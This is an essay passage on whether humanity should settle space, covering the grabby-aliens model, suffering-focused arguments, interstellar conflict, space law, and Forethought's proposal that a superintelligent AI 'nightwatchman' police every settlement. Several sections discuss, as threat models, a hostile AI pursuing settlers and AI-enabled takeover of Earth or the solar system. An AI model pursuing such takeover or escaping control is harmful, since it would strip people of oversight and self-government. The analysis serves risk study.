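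In a more recent survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields to give probabilities and explain their reasoning. Many expected that within a decade of the first digital mind, such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans. They disagreed about whether that welfare would be positive or negative overall. The survey covered only digital minds, not the whole future, and Caviola and Saad caution that it may overrepresent experts who think such minds are especially likely or important.

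### If others will go anyway

Tomasik thinks that people determined to expand into space would be hard to stop without extreme measures, and that those who develop the technology will end up with most of the power. He therefore recommends a bargain in which people who fear suffering stop opposing expansion, and those who want to expand agree to take more care. The latter might promise not to spread wildlife or run simulations full of suffering, and to look for humane ways to build any subroutines that could feel.

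To see why he prefers this, suppose campaigners have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing expansion, or a 10% chance of persuading the settlers to halve the suffering they cause. Persuasion prevents 5% of the suffering on average, 500 times as much as trying to stop expansion. These numbers are invented, but persuasion should usually do better, because most people who want to fill the galaxy with happy lives would also want to avoid creating miserable ones. Even someone who thinks no happiness can offset suffering has reason to accept expansion in exchange for halving the suffering, because that is a large gain whether or not expansion is a mistake.

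Anthis reaches a similar practical conclusion without deciding whether expansion would be good. He would put more effort into improving the quality of future lives and less into making sure there are many of them. Improving their quality makes a good future better and may prevent some of the worst suffering in a bad one.

A gloomy forecast doesn't justify trying to cause human extinction. Killing everyone would be monstrous on almost any moral view, and the forecast could easily be wrong. An attempt would also probably fail, since most catastrophes would leave survivors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a global catastrophe could leave the world with worse values and set off reckless arms races over dangerous technology. The survivors' descendants might still settle the galaxy and treat the minds they created there more cruelly than we would.

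## Would someone else fill the universe anyway?

Bostrom's argument about wasted starlight assumes that if humanity doesn't use a galaxy, nobody will. Pessimists usually assume the same when they say that staying at home would prevent suffering. But if another civilisation would settle the same galaxies, human expansion mainly changes who uses them. Its value is then the difference between what we would make of those galaxies and what would become of them without us.

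Let v be the value we would create with each unit of resources we took. Suppose that without us, others would eventually take a share s of those resources and use them with average value a, and the rest would go unused. The gain from our going is then

v − s·a.

The table sets v at 1.

| Share others would take (s) | They do as well as us (a = 1) | Half as well (a = 0.5) | They create nothing of value (a = 0) | They are as bad as we are good (a = −1) |
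|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.9 |

If others would take 90% of the resources we left unused and use them as well as we would, our expansion would add only a tenth of the value it seems to. If they would make only worthless things, such as paperclips, their arrival wouldn't affect the value of our expansion. If they would create misery as bad as our use of the resources would be good, keeping them out would nearly double that value.

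Human expansion could also be bad and still be better than what would happen without it. If someone puts v at −0.5, a at −1 and s at 0.9, the gain from expansion is 0.4, so they should favour it. Conversely, machines from Earth that create nothing good or bad would do harm if they displaced neighbours who would have created something wonderful.

The formula can also be used to compare work on survival with work on quality. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of expanding, and v and a are both 1. Raising that chance by one percentage point gains 0.01 if s is zero, but only 0.001 if s is 0.9. Making whatever humanity builds 1% better gains 0.005 in both cases.

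If humans died out, another species on Earth might develop technology and settle space instead. Even if that took 100 million years, the species could still settle nearly everything we could have. Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, quotes an exchange in which MacAskill said one could reasonably give a 90% chance that such a species would arise, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the systems we would have settled. If these chances are independent, and every such species expands, the resources have only a 1 in 100 chance of going unused. Ord replied that he thinks it more likely that we are alone in the region we can affect.

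### Hanson's model of a filling universe

The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors think alien civilisations may already have settled almost half of the universe. Their 2021 paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, models "grabby" civilisations, which spread in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop only where they meet one another.

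The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times as long, so if life can arise around them, most civilisations should appear in the distant future. Our early arrival is even more surprising if evolution has to pass through several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take much longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T grows as T^n, so with six steps, doubling the time a planet stays habitable multiplies the chance by 64. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

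Their solution is that if expanding civilisations soon fill the universe, nobody can evolve in unclaimed space after that, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have arrived early.

One of the model's three parameters is the power n, which sets how steeply the birth rate of such civilisations rises over time. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from Earth's history. When hard steps all fit into a planet's lifetime, they are evenly spaced on average, however hard each one is. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after it opened, which suggests 12.5 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests 3.9. After allowing for various complications, Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

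Hanson and colleagues use the present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, to set the overall rate at which expanding civilisations begin. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming one within ten million years, and that our moment in cosmic history is typical of when such civilisations begin. The universe's present age is then like a random draw from their starting dates, and it counts as evidence even if humanity never expands.

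The remaining parameter is speed, which they infer from the empty sky. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and spreads at a tenth of light speed would be visible from here for nine billion years before it arrived. At nine tenths of light speed, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. Slow civilisations should therefore show up as patches in the sky, most of them much larger than the full moon. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that any expanding civilisations are spreading at more than half the speed of light.

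With these values, expanding civilisations now control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is less than 0.2% of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. The neighbours would otherwise have settled nearly everything our descendants settled, so s is close to 1. It is slightly below 1 because the neighbours would arrive later, after more of the stars had burned out.

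Under the model, finding ruins elsewhere in the Milky Way would also be bad news. If even one other civilisation has ever arisen in our galaxy, then fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations go on to expand, and humanity would presumably face similar odds.

These estimates assume that expanding civilisations exist and that our date is typical of when they arise. They aren't based on any sign of aliens. If complex life can't develop around small, long-lived stars, our early date needs much less explaining. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if such stars are ruled out almost entirely, and that life may be able to take very different paths from Earth's. That is a fair point, but nobody has seen life take any of those paths.

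The speed estimate also depends on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without harvesting the energy of whole galaxies, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is out there. Hanson and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular borders. Quiet settlers might expand more slowly than the model assumes. They might also let most of the starlight in the galaxies they reach go to waste.

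### We may be alone

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that ignoring our uncertainty leads us to expect that so many planets would have produced aliens, and so to infer from their apparent absence that something must be stopping them. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a single best guess for each factor, such as how often life starts on a suitable planet. But scientists' uncertainty about that factor alone spans dozens of powers of ten.

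Suppose there is a 50% chance that an average galaxy has 100 civilisations, and a 50% chance that only one galaxy in a million billion has any. Then there is an even chance that we are alone in everything we can see, and finding nobody when we look makes that chance much higher. An empty sky seems astonishing only if we go by the average across the two cases, which is about 50 civilisations per galaxy.

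Sandberg, Drexler and Ord find that, given what we know, it wouldn't be at all surprising if we were alone in the Milky Way or even in the observable universe. In a blog post about the paper, Sandberg stresses that this means we could be alone, not that we are. If we are alone, and no other species on Earth takes our place, s is zero and the resources would go to waste.

If you give both pictures some credence and value adds up across galaxies, you should weight each value of s by the number of galaxies at stake as well as by its probability. Suppose you are 99% sure that Hanson's model is right and humanity would get 30 million galaxies, with a 1% chance that we are alone and could have all 20 billion. The empty universe then accounts for about 87% of the expected number of galaxies humanity would settle, so you should act as if s were about 0.13, even though you are nearly certain that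 others are coming.

### What our own existence might tell us

In 2019, Lukas Finnveden argued for again giving weight to the possibility that the universe is crowded. His argument uses the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from the fact that you exist. Under this rule, a hypothesis becomes more likely in proportion to how many observers in your situation it predicts.

Suppose it seems equally likely that one galaxy in a million or one in a trillion produces an expanding civilisation. The more crowded universe contains a million times as many civilisations in our position, so under the rule it is a million times more likely. A universe with one in every thousand galaxies would be more likely still, except that another civilisation would then almost certainly have reached us by now. The most likely answer is therefore that expanding civilisations are about as common as they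 can be without our having met one.

Finnveden combined this with a simulation in which civilisations spread at 80% of light speed and keep whatever they reach first. On average, others had already taken 95% of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth arrived. Others would eventually have taken 64% of the 5% that Earth got, and the rest would have stayed empty. So s is 0.64, and if others would use that space as well as we would, our expansion is worth 36% of what it would be if nobody else were coming. Under other assumptions about travel and planet formation, s ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

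People who reject the self-indication assumption may still have to act as if it were true. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of you facing the same choice. On some theories of rational choice, you should decide as if choosing for all of them, since they will do whatever you do. A crowded universe has more copies, which makes up for the smaller territory each one's descendants get. This version of the argument depends on a vast universe, a decision theory that many philosophers reject, and a view on which value adds up across all the regions the copies' descendants settle.

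The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence, which is that it can make someone almost certain that the universe is full of civilisations before any telescope has found one. In a 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook points out that Hanson's paper implicitly uses a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, on which you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Cook works through both rules and the decision-theoretic version.

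Riché uses Finnveden's and Cook's results to estimate how much of humanity's share others would recover if we never expanded. He gets 64% from Finnveden's and about 84% from Cook's, the second being approximate because he read it off a chart. Both figures assume that we should count our exact copies. If we shouldn't, he thinks they drop below 1% and 50% respectively. These estimates therefore depend more on whether we should count copies than on most of the astronomy.

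### Would they do better or worse than us?

Hanson and colleagues defend their model by pointing out that species and cultures on Earth have repeatedly spread into empty territory, and that selection favours whatever behaviour helps them do so, regardless of anyone's motives. A pessimist could conclude that the civilisations with the most galaxies will be the ones that sacrificed everything else to growth. But if humanity expands too, the same pressure will act on our descendants and would lower v along with a. The pressure alone therefore gives no reason to prefer our expansion to theirs, unless some difference between our starting points persists despite it.

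Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a civilisation descended from us is more likely than an alien one to want what we would want after careful reflection, because that probably depends on human brains and human culture. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, aliens would create almost nothing worth having, and we could ignore them in the formula. If careful thinkers everywhere discover the same moral truths, aliens might create nearly as much value as our descendants would, so a could be close to v.

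Our record offers limited support for the view that humans are morally better than a species that might replace us. Riché quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who notes that humans have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but have also committed genocide, built factory farms and shown unusual levels of planned aggression for a primate. Tomasik guesses that a random replacement would be less compassionate than humans, partly because humans prize compassion and another species might prize something else. He adds that bonobos might have done better than us and chimpanzees worse.

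Selection might also favour kindness. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a species that never stopped fighting would be unlikely to reach the stars. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) describes another reason for advanced AIs to cooperate. An AI that already has enormous resources benefits little from more, so it loses little by giving some away or trading them.

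Neither argument shows that expanding civilisations would be good to everyone in their power. Tomasik replies that a species could keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through a loyalty that excludes outsiders. Trade protects those who can offer something in return, which farm animals can't. Civilisations that care least about extra resources will presumably expand least, so those that still want more would take most galaxies.

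Riché guesses that other civilisations would create 95 to 99% as much value per unit of resources as we would. His reasons are that we know so little about the distant future that our estimates for different civilisations should be close together, and that only similar kinds of civilisation may get past the many hurdles on the way to space. He uses a more cautious 90% in his calculations. With s at 84%, the gain from human expansion is then about a quarter of v.

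A critic objected that we can influence what humans do but not what aliens do. Riché answered that his claim is about how much value each would create on average, not about whom we can influence. That is a fair reply, and the critic's point fits Riché's advice to work on the quality of our future. But ignorance about aliens justifies equal estimates of that value only for someone who values nothing particularly human. Anyone who wants the galaxies to contain friendship, music or jokes as humans know them should expect more of these from humans, even if they know nothing about aliens.

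For people who mainly fear suffering, that familiarity is a drawback. Tomasik points out that minds modelled on ours may be more capable of what we would recognise as suffering. DiGiovanni notes that beings with very different values would tend to create less of what we care about, good or bad, though he doubts the difference in suffering would be large. If human expansion had a value of −0.5, and aliens would otherwise take 90% of the same galaxies with an average value of −0.1, our expansion would still make things worse by 0.41.

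## Safety, conflict and control among distant settlements

Many people with no firm view about the value of distant lives still favour expansion as insurance against extinction. One catastrophe could kill everyone while we all live on Earth, but not if some people lived beyond its reach. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, is sympathetic to this argument but points out that it works only for disasters that can strike one settlement without striking the rest.

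### Which risks distance removes

Distance would protect a settlement on Mars from an asteroid that destroyed life on Earth. It might also protect the settlement from a war on Earth, if nobody aimed missiles at Mars. It would help much less against a hostile AI, because an AI that had defeated everyone on Earth could build rockets and follow the survivors. Gottlieb cites Ord's view that such an AI would probably reach every settlement. Some dangers might even cross space at the speed of light, such as vacuum decay, a speculative event in which a bubble of altered physics would spread and destroy all the matter it met.

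Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance per century of a local disaster that wipes it out, independently of the others. Suppose there is also a chance q of a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. With n settlements, the chance that nobody survives the century is

q + (1 − q) × 0.1^n.

In the table, q is zero in the second column and 1% in the third. In the last column, the shared danger comes from the settlements themselves, each of which has a 0.1% chance per century of doing something that kills everyone, such as building a hostile AI.

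| Settlements | Local risks only | With a 1% shared risk | With a 0.1% risk to everyone from each settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 63% |

The second settlement provides most of the protection, and the total risk can't fall below the shared risk however many settlements there are. In the last column, three settlements are safest, and with more than about 106, humanity is in greater danger than if it had stayed on Earth. The figures are invented, but the risk will follow a similar pattern whenever every settlement can endanger all the others.

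The value of the insurance therefore depends on how much of the danger is local. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, puts the traditional estimate of the risk that an asteroid wipes out humanity at about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. Ord, whom Gottlieb also cites, puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. If both figures are roughly right, protection against asteroids alone would remove almost none of the danger. Nearly all of the danger comes from human activity, and a distant settlement helps only against the human-made threats that stay on Earth.

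Settlements would also take a long time to provide this insurance, because they couldn't survive the loss of Earth until they stopped needing its supplies. Gottlieb cites an estimate that building a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century. The money might do more good if it were spent on bunkers or food stores on Earth. Gottlieb replies that people may pay for settlements because they find them inspiring, so the money wouldn't necessarily be taken from other safety measures.

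### Torres's case against spreading out

The philosopher Torres thinks that settlements would endanger one another. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), Torres concludes that humanity's annihilation could become more likely in a colonised universe. Torres also made this argument in an academic paper that year, and Danaher lays out the argument's premises in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

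The argument comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people without a government would fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation. Fear alone can lead to conflict. In Nautilus, Torres describes two neighbours who don't fully trust each other. One takes steps to defend herself, the other starts carrying a knife in case she is planning to attack, and the first then buys a gun. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Hobbes's solution was a Leviathan, a government strong enough to keep the peace.

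Torres argues that no Leviathan, or central authority, could keep the peace among settlements around different stars. Settlers would adapt to different worlds and perhaps redesign their bodies and minds, until they were separate species who couldn't understand one another's feelings. They would be too far apart to share institutions. They might also have weapons so destructive that the threat of retaliation no longer deterred anyone. In one of Torres's scenarios, a settlement decides to end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer. Torres also sees no guarantee that distant settlements would be democracies or close trading partners, which seldom fight each other. Torres therefore wants to put off settling space, and writes "the longer the delay, the better".

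The speed of light makes the security dilemma worse. Suppose two settlements are 100 light years apart and one fires a weapon at the other that travels at 99% of light speed. The light from the launch arrives only about a year before the weapon. At 99.9%, the warning is about five weeks. A settlement that waits for proof of hostility may have no time to respond, so it has a reason to arm in advance and perhaps to strike first.

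But the delay also makes an attack much harder to plan. The attacker sees its target as it was 100 years ago, and the weapon takes another century to arrive, so the target has 200 years to change. The attacker then waits a further century to learn whether the strike worked. In a reply to Torres, the astronomer Ćirković argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage because their supplies and forces are already there. He also sees little to gain from plunder, because even if settlers had claimed 99% of the Milky Way's stars, billions of undefended ones would remain.

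Ćirković finds galaxy-destroying weapons absurd. Pulling the Milky Way's visible stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. Even then, the stars would take tens or hundreds of millions of years to drift apart. This is a good objection to the idea of galaxy-destroying weapons, but people live on planets and in habitats, which take far less energy to destroy.

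His reply to the argument from fear is less convincing. He claims that aggression comes from natural selection and that designed minds will be free of it. But he also says in the same paper that an AI devoted to building spaceships would easily beat one devoted to paperclips, and so would fill the universe with its own values. That is also selection, and it would favour peaceful minds only if they spread faster. A settlement could also fear its neighbours without being aggressive itself.

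Danaher objects that settlements that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and he asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. People crowded together on Earth may be in more danger from one another. Ćirković adds that humans will probably diversify even if they stay on Earth, where enemies are within easy reach, and that preventing that diversification would take a repressive government. But people on Earth can also meet, inspect each other's weapons and share a government. Torres worries about settlements whose people are too different to trust each other and live too far apart to check what the others are doing.

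As Danaher presents it, the argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war. That may be enough for Torres, who favours choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But this rule could justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger, and staying on Earth has terrible possible outcomes too. Ćirković points out that if interstellar war is as easy as Torres thinks, a humanity that never left Earth would be helpless against any hostile aliens. Weighing the outcomes by probability would require a good estimate of how likely such wars are, which nobody has.

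### Deudney's warning about the solar system

The dangers Torres describes mostly lie far in the future, but the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his 2020 book, *Dark Skies*, that even expansion within the solar system would create catastrophic risks. *Is space colonization desirable?*, a review of the book, emphasises his point that space programmes began as part of the Cold War arms race, a history their enthusiasts have never fully faced.

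Gottlieb goes through six dangers that Deudney describes. Expansion could create new causes of war and new ways to fight. It could turn natural threats into weapons, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Settlers might abandon restrictions that people on Earth had managed to maintain on dangerous technology. Expansion could also help tyrants, produce human descendants who are strangers to one another, and lead to inventions whose risks nobody has foreseen.

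On asteroids, Gottlieb replies that we have to compare the added risk of a deliberate strike with the reduced risk of a natural one. Bases around the solar system could reach more asteroids, and sooner. But this comparison may favour Deudney. If the natural risk is one in a million per century, even an equally small risk of a deliberate strike would cancel the whole benefit.

Gottlieb doubts that settlers would relax limits on AI, because they would know that a hostile AI could reach them wherever they lived. But knowing that a technology is dangerous doesn't always stop people from building it, especially if they expect a rival to build it first. He answers some of the other worries better, by arguing that people on Earth may redesign themselves and invent dangerous things even if no one settles space. Isolated laboratories in space might even make some experiments safer.

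He says less about tyranny. He expects settlers to have fewer freedoms than people on Earth, at least at first, but doubts that this would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Their rulers would still have a lot of power, since anyone who controls a settlement's air supply can threaten everyone in it, and the settlers may have nowhere else to go.

According to Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney accepts communication satellites and space activities that help with nuclear security or environmental protection. His proposed programme focuses on rules and restraint. Boston Review's *Dark Skies* calls it dull but defends it as sensible.

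### How far a government could reach

How much of this a government could prevent depends on how quickly it can learn of trouble and respond. Gottlieb relies on Kevin Kohler's study of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can hold a territory together if messages take no more than about three months to cross it one way and an army takes no more than six. From this, Gottlieb puts the limit of the governable universe at about six light months from the centre. Kohler's limit for messages would make it only three. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, far outside either limit.

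Ćirković thinks communication delays of years or decades are comparable to those in ancient empires, particularly if people live much longer. But a message to the nearest star would take about 17 times as long as Kohler's limit. Rulers who lived a thousand years might be patient enough to wait for a reply, but a rebellion or war could still be over before they heard about it.

Haqq-Misra (2023) points out in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that a Martian settlement could get supplies from Earth about every 26 months, when the planets are closest, but an interstellar ship would have to make or recycle everything it needed. Its population would have to stay within the capacity of its life support, and nobody could join from outside. The crew would need a way to train successors and hand over authority for generations. Since asking Earth for instructions would take years, they would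 have to make many decisions themselves. Haqq-Misra concludes that any plan for governing such a mission must be technically possible, sustainable for a very long time, and plausibly reachable from present politics.

A settlement could still have a strong government of its own and live in peace with neighbours it never hears from. But people on Earth couldn't count on correcting it later, so anyone who wants to impose rules has to do so before the ships leave.

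### Three chances to take control

If nobody can govern distant settlements, whoever sends the first probes could enormously influence what happens in the galaxy. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, describes three stages at which one person, company or state might take control. In the first, someone could dominate Earth, probably with the most powerful AI or with machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, someone could dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm that captures most of the Sun's energy. After that, rivals might compete for the rest of the galaxy.

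Stone guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of what matters and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third. The owner of a swarm could block other people's launches, and anyone travelling to another star without one would have a slower and more expensive trip. So a struggle over the galaxy would probably end before anyone left the solar system.

A small lead in building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could be decisive because the first collectors power the construction of more. Suppose two builders each double their collectors every year, and one starts five years earlier. The leader always has 32 times as many, so when it has surrounded the Sun, its rival has hardly any sunlight left to catch. If collectors double every month, a lead of five months has the same effect.

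Catching up is even harder in Stone's own model, where the first builder's collectors multiply about 80-fold in the first four years. If the leader began with $500 million worth of collectors, a rival who started four years later would have to invest $40 billion to match it. The leader might also disguise the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, though Stone is only about 20% sure that this could work.

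One critic of his argument replied that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, so everyone with the technology would race to expand and nobody would wait a year while a rival pulled ahead. Another critic thought that industry on Earth could grow so much that one country might dominate the rest before the Sun's energy mattered. Both accept that a lead can compound, but they expect this to happen on Earth first.

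Stone answers that a country losing the race on Earth might devote all its resources to space. The reward could justify this, since a thousandth of a complete swarm would catch roughly two million times as much sunlight as Earth does. But the country would have to survive until the swarm was working, and a stronger rival could attack its launch sites before then.

A third critic pointed out that most of the technology doesn't exist. The people working on it have little money and rarely work together, and the critic compared the remaining gap to the one between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. A research programme larger than Apollo might close the gap sooner, but it would be very hard to hide. That difficulty makes a secret takeover of the Sun less likely, though it doesn't prevent an open race. If AI speeds up engineering as much as Stone expects, the gap could also close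 much faster than at today's pace.

### A guard on every probe

If one power controlled the first launches, or several agreed to share them, they could send rules with the probes. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to police the settlement the probe founds. The name comes from Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The proposal develops an idea mentioned in *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project.

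Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to prevent three kinds of harm. Settlers might race to claim territory and use whole stars' worth of energy to send their probes slightly faster. A settlement might destroy everyone else, for example by setting off vacuum decay, if that is physically possible. Or it might create suffering on an astronomical scale.

Any one settlement may have only a tiny chance of doing such things, but there could be a great many settlements. If people settled all 10^22 reachable stars and one settlement in a billion did something terrible, there would be ten trillion such settlements. Stone similarly argues that if one star system in a million would eventually cause a galaxy-wide disaster, settling a billion systems in the Milky Way alone makes disaster almost certain.

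Punishment from outside would be too slow, because settlements in nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a crime and respond. They might also decide that it was none of their business. If defenders have the advantage that Ćirković expects, which makes conquest unlikely, outsiders may be unable to stop torture in another settlement even if they want to. Safeguards therefore have to exist within each settlement from the start.

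The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else there. It would watch for large industrial projects and new AIs that could challenge it, and check how people used their computers. It would stop any probe that lacked a copy of itself or broke the rules against wasteful racing. Otherwise, Forethought wants the settlers to govern themselves as they like.

Nightwatchmen could also make trade between distant settlements possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to make hedonium, which Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl could keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could make sure that Andy kept his side. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen might also collect taxes to fund things like research or defence against aliens.

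The most serious danger is lock-in, fixing rules or values for so long that later generations can't change them. Forethought acknowledges that we should be glad no past government could lock in its rules or values. A nightwatchman built by people who saw nothing wrong with slavery might have protected slave owners' property for a billion years. Leaving room for changes is also risky, because people could rewrite the rules to allow whatever they wanted.

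Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the rules, perhaps after a vote, and send the changes to every nightwatchman. But if settlements are a billion light years apart, collecting the votes would take at least a billion years, and sending out the result would take at least another billion. Because space is expanding, some settlements might never receive it. News of a new way to destroy the universe would travel no faster than vacuum decay itself. Settlers would therefore mostly have to keep the rules they started with.

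The nightwatchmen might also go wrong. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. If settlements are divided equally among 100 designs with independent flaws, they almost certainly won't all fail, but there is a 63% chance that at least one design will. Using many designs is much safer if a flaw harms only the settlements that have it, but much more dangerous if one unguarded settlement can destroy all the others.

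Many people would also hate to live under permanent surveillance, however narrow its purpose. Forethought suggests nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy couldn't then spread to the rest, but the nightwatchmen would no longer prevent torture within any of them. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if engineers couldn't guarantee that nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules. It also says people should choose those rules only after careful reflection, even if that delays the first probes.

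### What the law says now

Present law falls far short of this. The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which had 115 parties when Haqq-Misra wrote, including every country able to launch spacecraft. It lets all countries explore and use space, but forbids them to claim territory there "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It also requires countries to avoid harmful contamination.

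The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise it. A country also keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people on board. A country can't own part of Mars, but its law can still apply to its citizens inside the buildings they put up there. *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars* (Bruhns and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes using this distinction to give settlers exclusive economic rights over limited plots of land without claiming sovereignty.

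Mining raises a similar problem. Since 2015, the United States has allowed its citizens to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, while denying that this gives it sovereignty over them. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have also authorised mining. This is usually compared to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration that the United States launched with seven other countries in 2020, reflect the same view of extracted resources but aren't legally binding. Critics think that mining breaks the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation.

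The comparison with fishing doesn't work for a project that uses up an entire planet. A company that dismantled Mercury would never have to claim the planet, yet it would own everything Mercury had been made of. A complete Dyson swarm might also violate the treaty by leaving other countries no sunlight to use. However, the treaty has no provision specifically about such a project and sets no limit on the size of a collection of solar panels.

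The treaty also has no specific provisions for other stars. Haqq-Misra argues that its wording covers all of space, so nobody may claim a planet around Alpha Centauri either. But it is hard to see how a government could supervise a probe for thousands of years, or inspect another country's probe once it has left. The treaty covers ownership of objects built on other worlds, but not who is responsible when a probe copies itself. The international guidelines on contamination that most space agencies follow have no specific requirements for interstellar missions.

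Haqq-Misra doubts that a new treaty would help, because countries with space programmes have resisted giving up power or sharing what they gain. The 1979 Moon Agreement defined the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, with their benefits to be shared fairly. When he wrote, only 17 countries had joined it, and none of them could launch spacecraft. This record is discouraging for the nightwatchman proposal, because a single country that refused to take part could send out unguarded probes. Haqq-Misra expects voluntary agreements and common practice to matter more, which gives a large role to whoever gets to space first.

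### The American lead in launching

For now, the United States has most of the world's launch capacity. A podcast episode from Forethought (2026) claims that SpaceX could give the country around 99% once its Starship rocket is flying. That would require 99 times the capacity of all other countries combined. If the rest of the world could launch 500 tonnes a year, the United States would need to launch 49,500 tonnes a year, or 495 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. If other countries copied the technology and increased their capacity tenfold, the same number of flights would give the United States about 91%.

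Launch costs will help determine how many flights there are. Gottlieb gives a price of $54,500 per kilogram for the Space Shuttle and says SpaceX's Falcon 9 cut launch costs by a factor of 20. The company's target for Starship is $10 per kilogram. According to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*, computing in orbit would need a price of around $100 per kilogram or less. If Starship reaches that price, AI companies could become major customers, whose spending would pay for more launches.

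The episode's guests, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, discuss whether the United States could use its lead to shut rivals out of space. The United States is already planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system that would include interceptors in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't clearly forbid such interceptors, because its ban on weapons in orbit covers only weapons of mass destruction. If they could reliably stop nuclear missiles, they might make it harder for other countries to deter an attack, giving those countries a reason to act before the system was ready.

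Rivals could jam or hack satellites, blind them with lasers from the ground, or attack launch sites. A country with 99% of launch capacity could still lose much of it if an enemy destroyed a few launch pads. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but choose not to use them. Those means could still affect its bargaining with China, because each side's position would depend partly on what the United States could do in space if talks failed.

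## Preserving, transforming or dividing the cosmos

Whoever controls the first launches will have to decide what the probes should do when they arrive. People who disagree about value could leave the cosmos as it is, transform all of it into whatever they think best, or divide it so that each group gets a part. Pessimists may want to leave it alone because they expect settlers to spread suffering. Some philosophers would protect even lifeless worlds because they think these worlds are valuable as they are.

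### Do dead planets have value?

In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* (1986), the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks nature is inventive everywhere, and he rejects the idea that Earth is a treasure surrounded by waste. The same laws produced Earth's forests, Saturn's rings and the constant eruptions on Jupiter's moon Io, and the probes that visited the outer planets found many things that no theory had predicted. Rolston calls this tendency to produce new kinds of order "projective nature". Its more distinctive products have what he calls "formed integrity", roughly a character and history of their own. He says Mars may be worth less than Earth, but it is no more a failed Earth than a rock is a failed tree.

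Rolston would protect places distinctive enough to deserve a proper name, places with extreme or exotic features, and places that record a lot of history. He would also protect places where nature is still active or may become so, places of great beauty, and places that would change how people see the world. Every rock has a little value because nature made it, but too little to guide decisions. He would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on Mare Imbrium, a lava plain on the Moon, but not in the crater Tycho, which has more historical interest.

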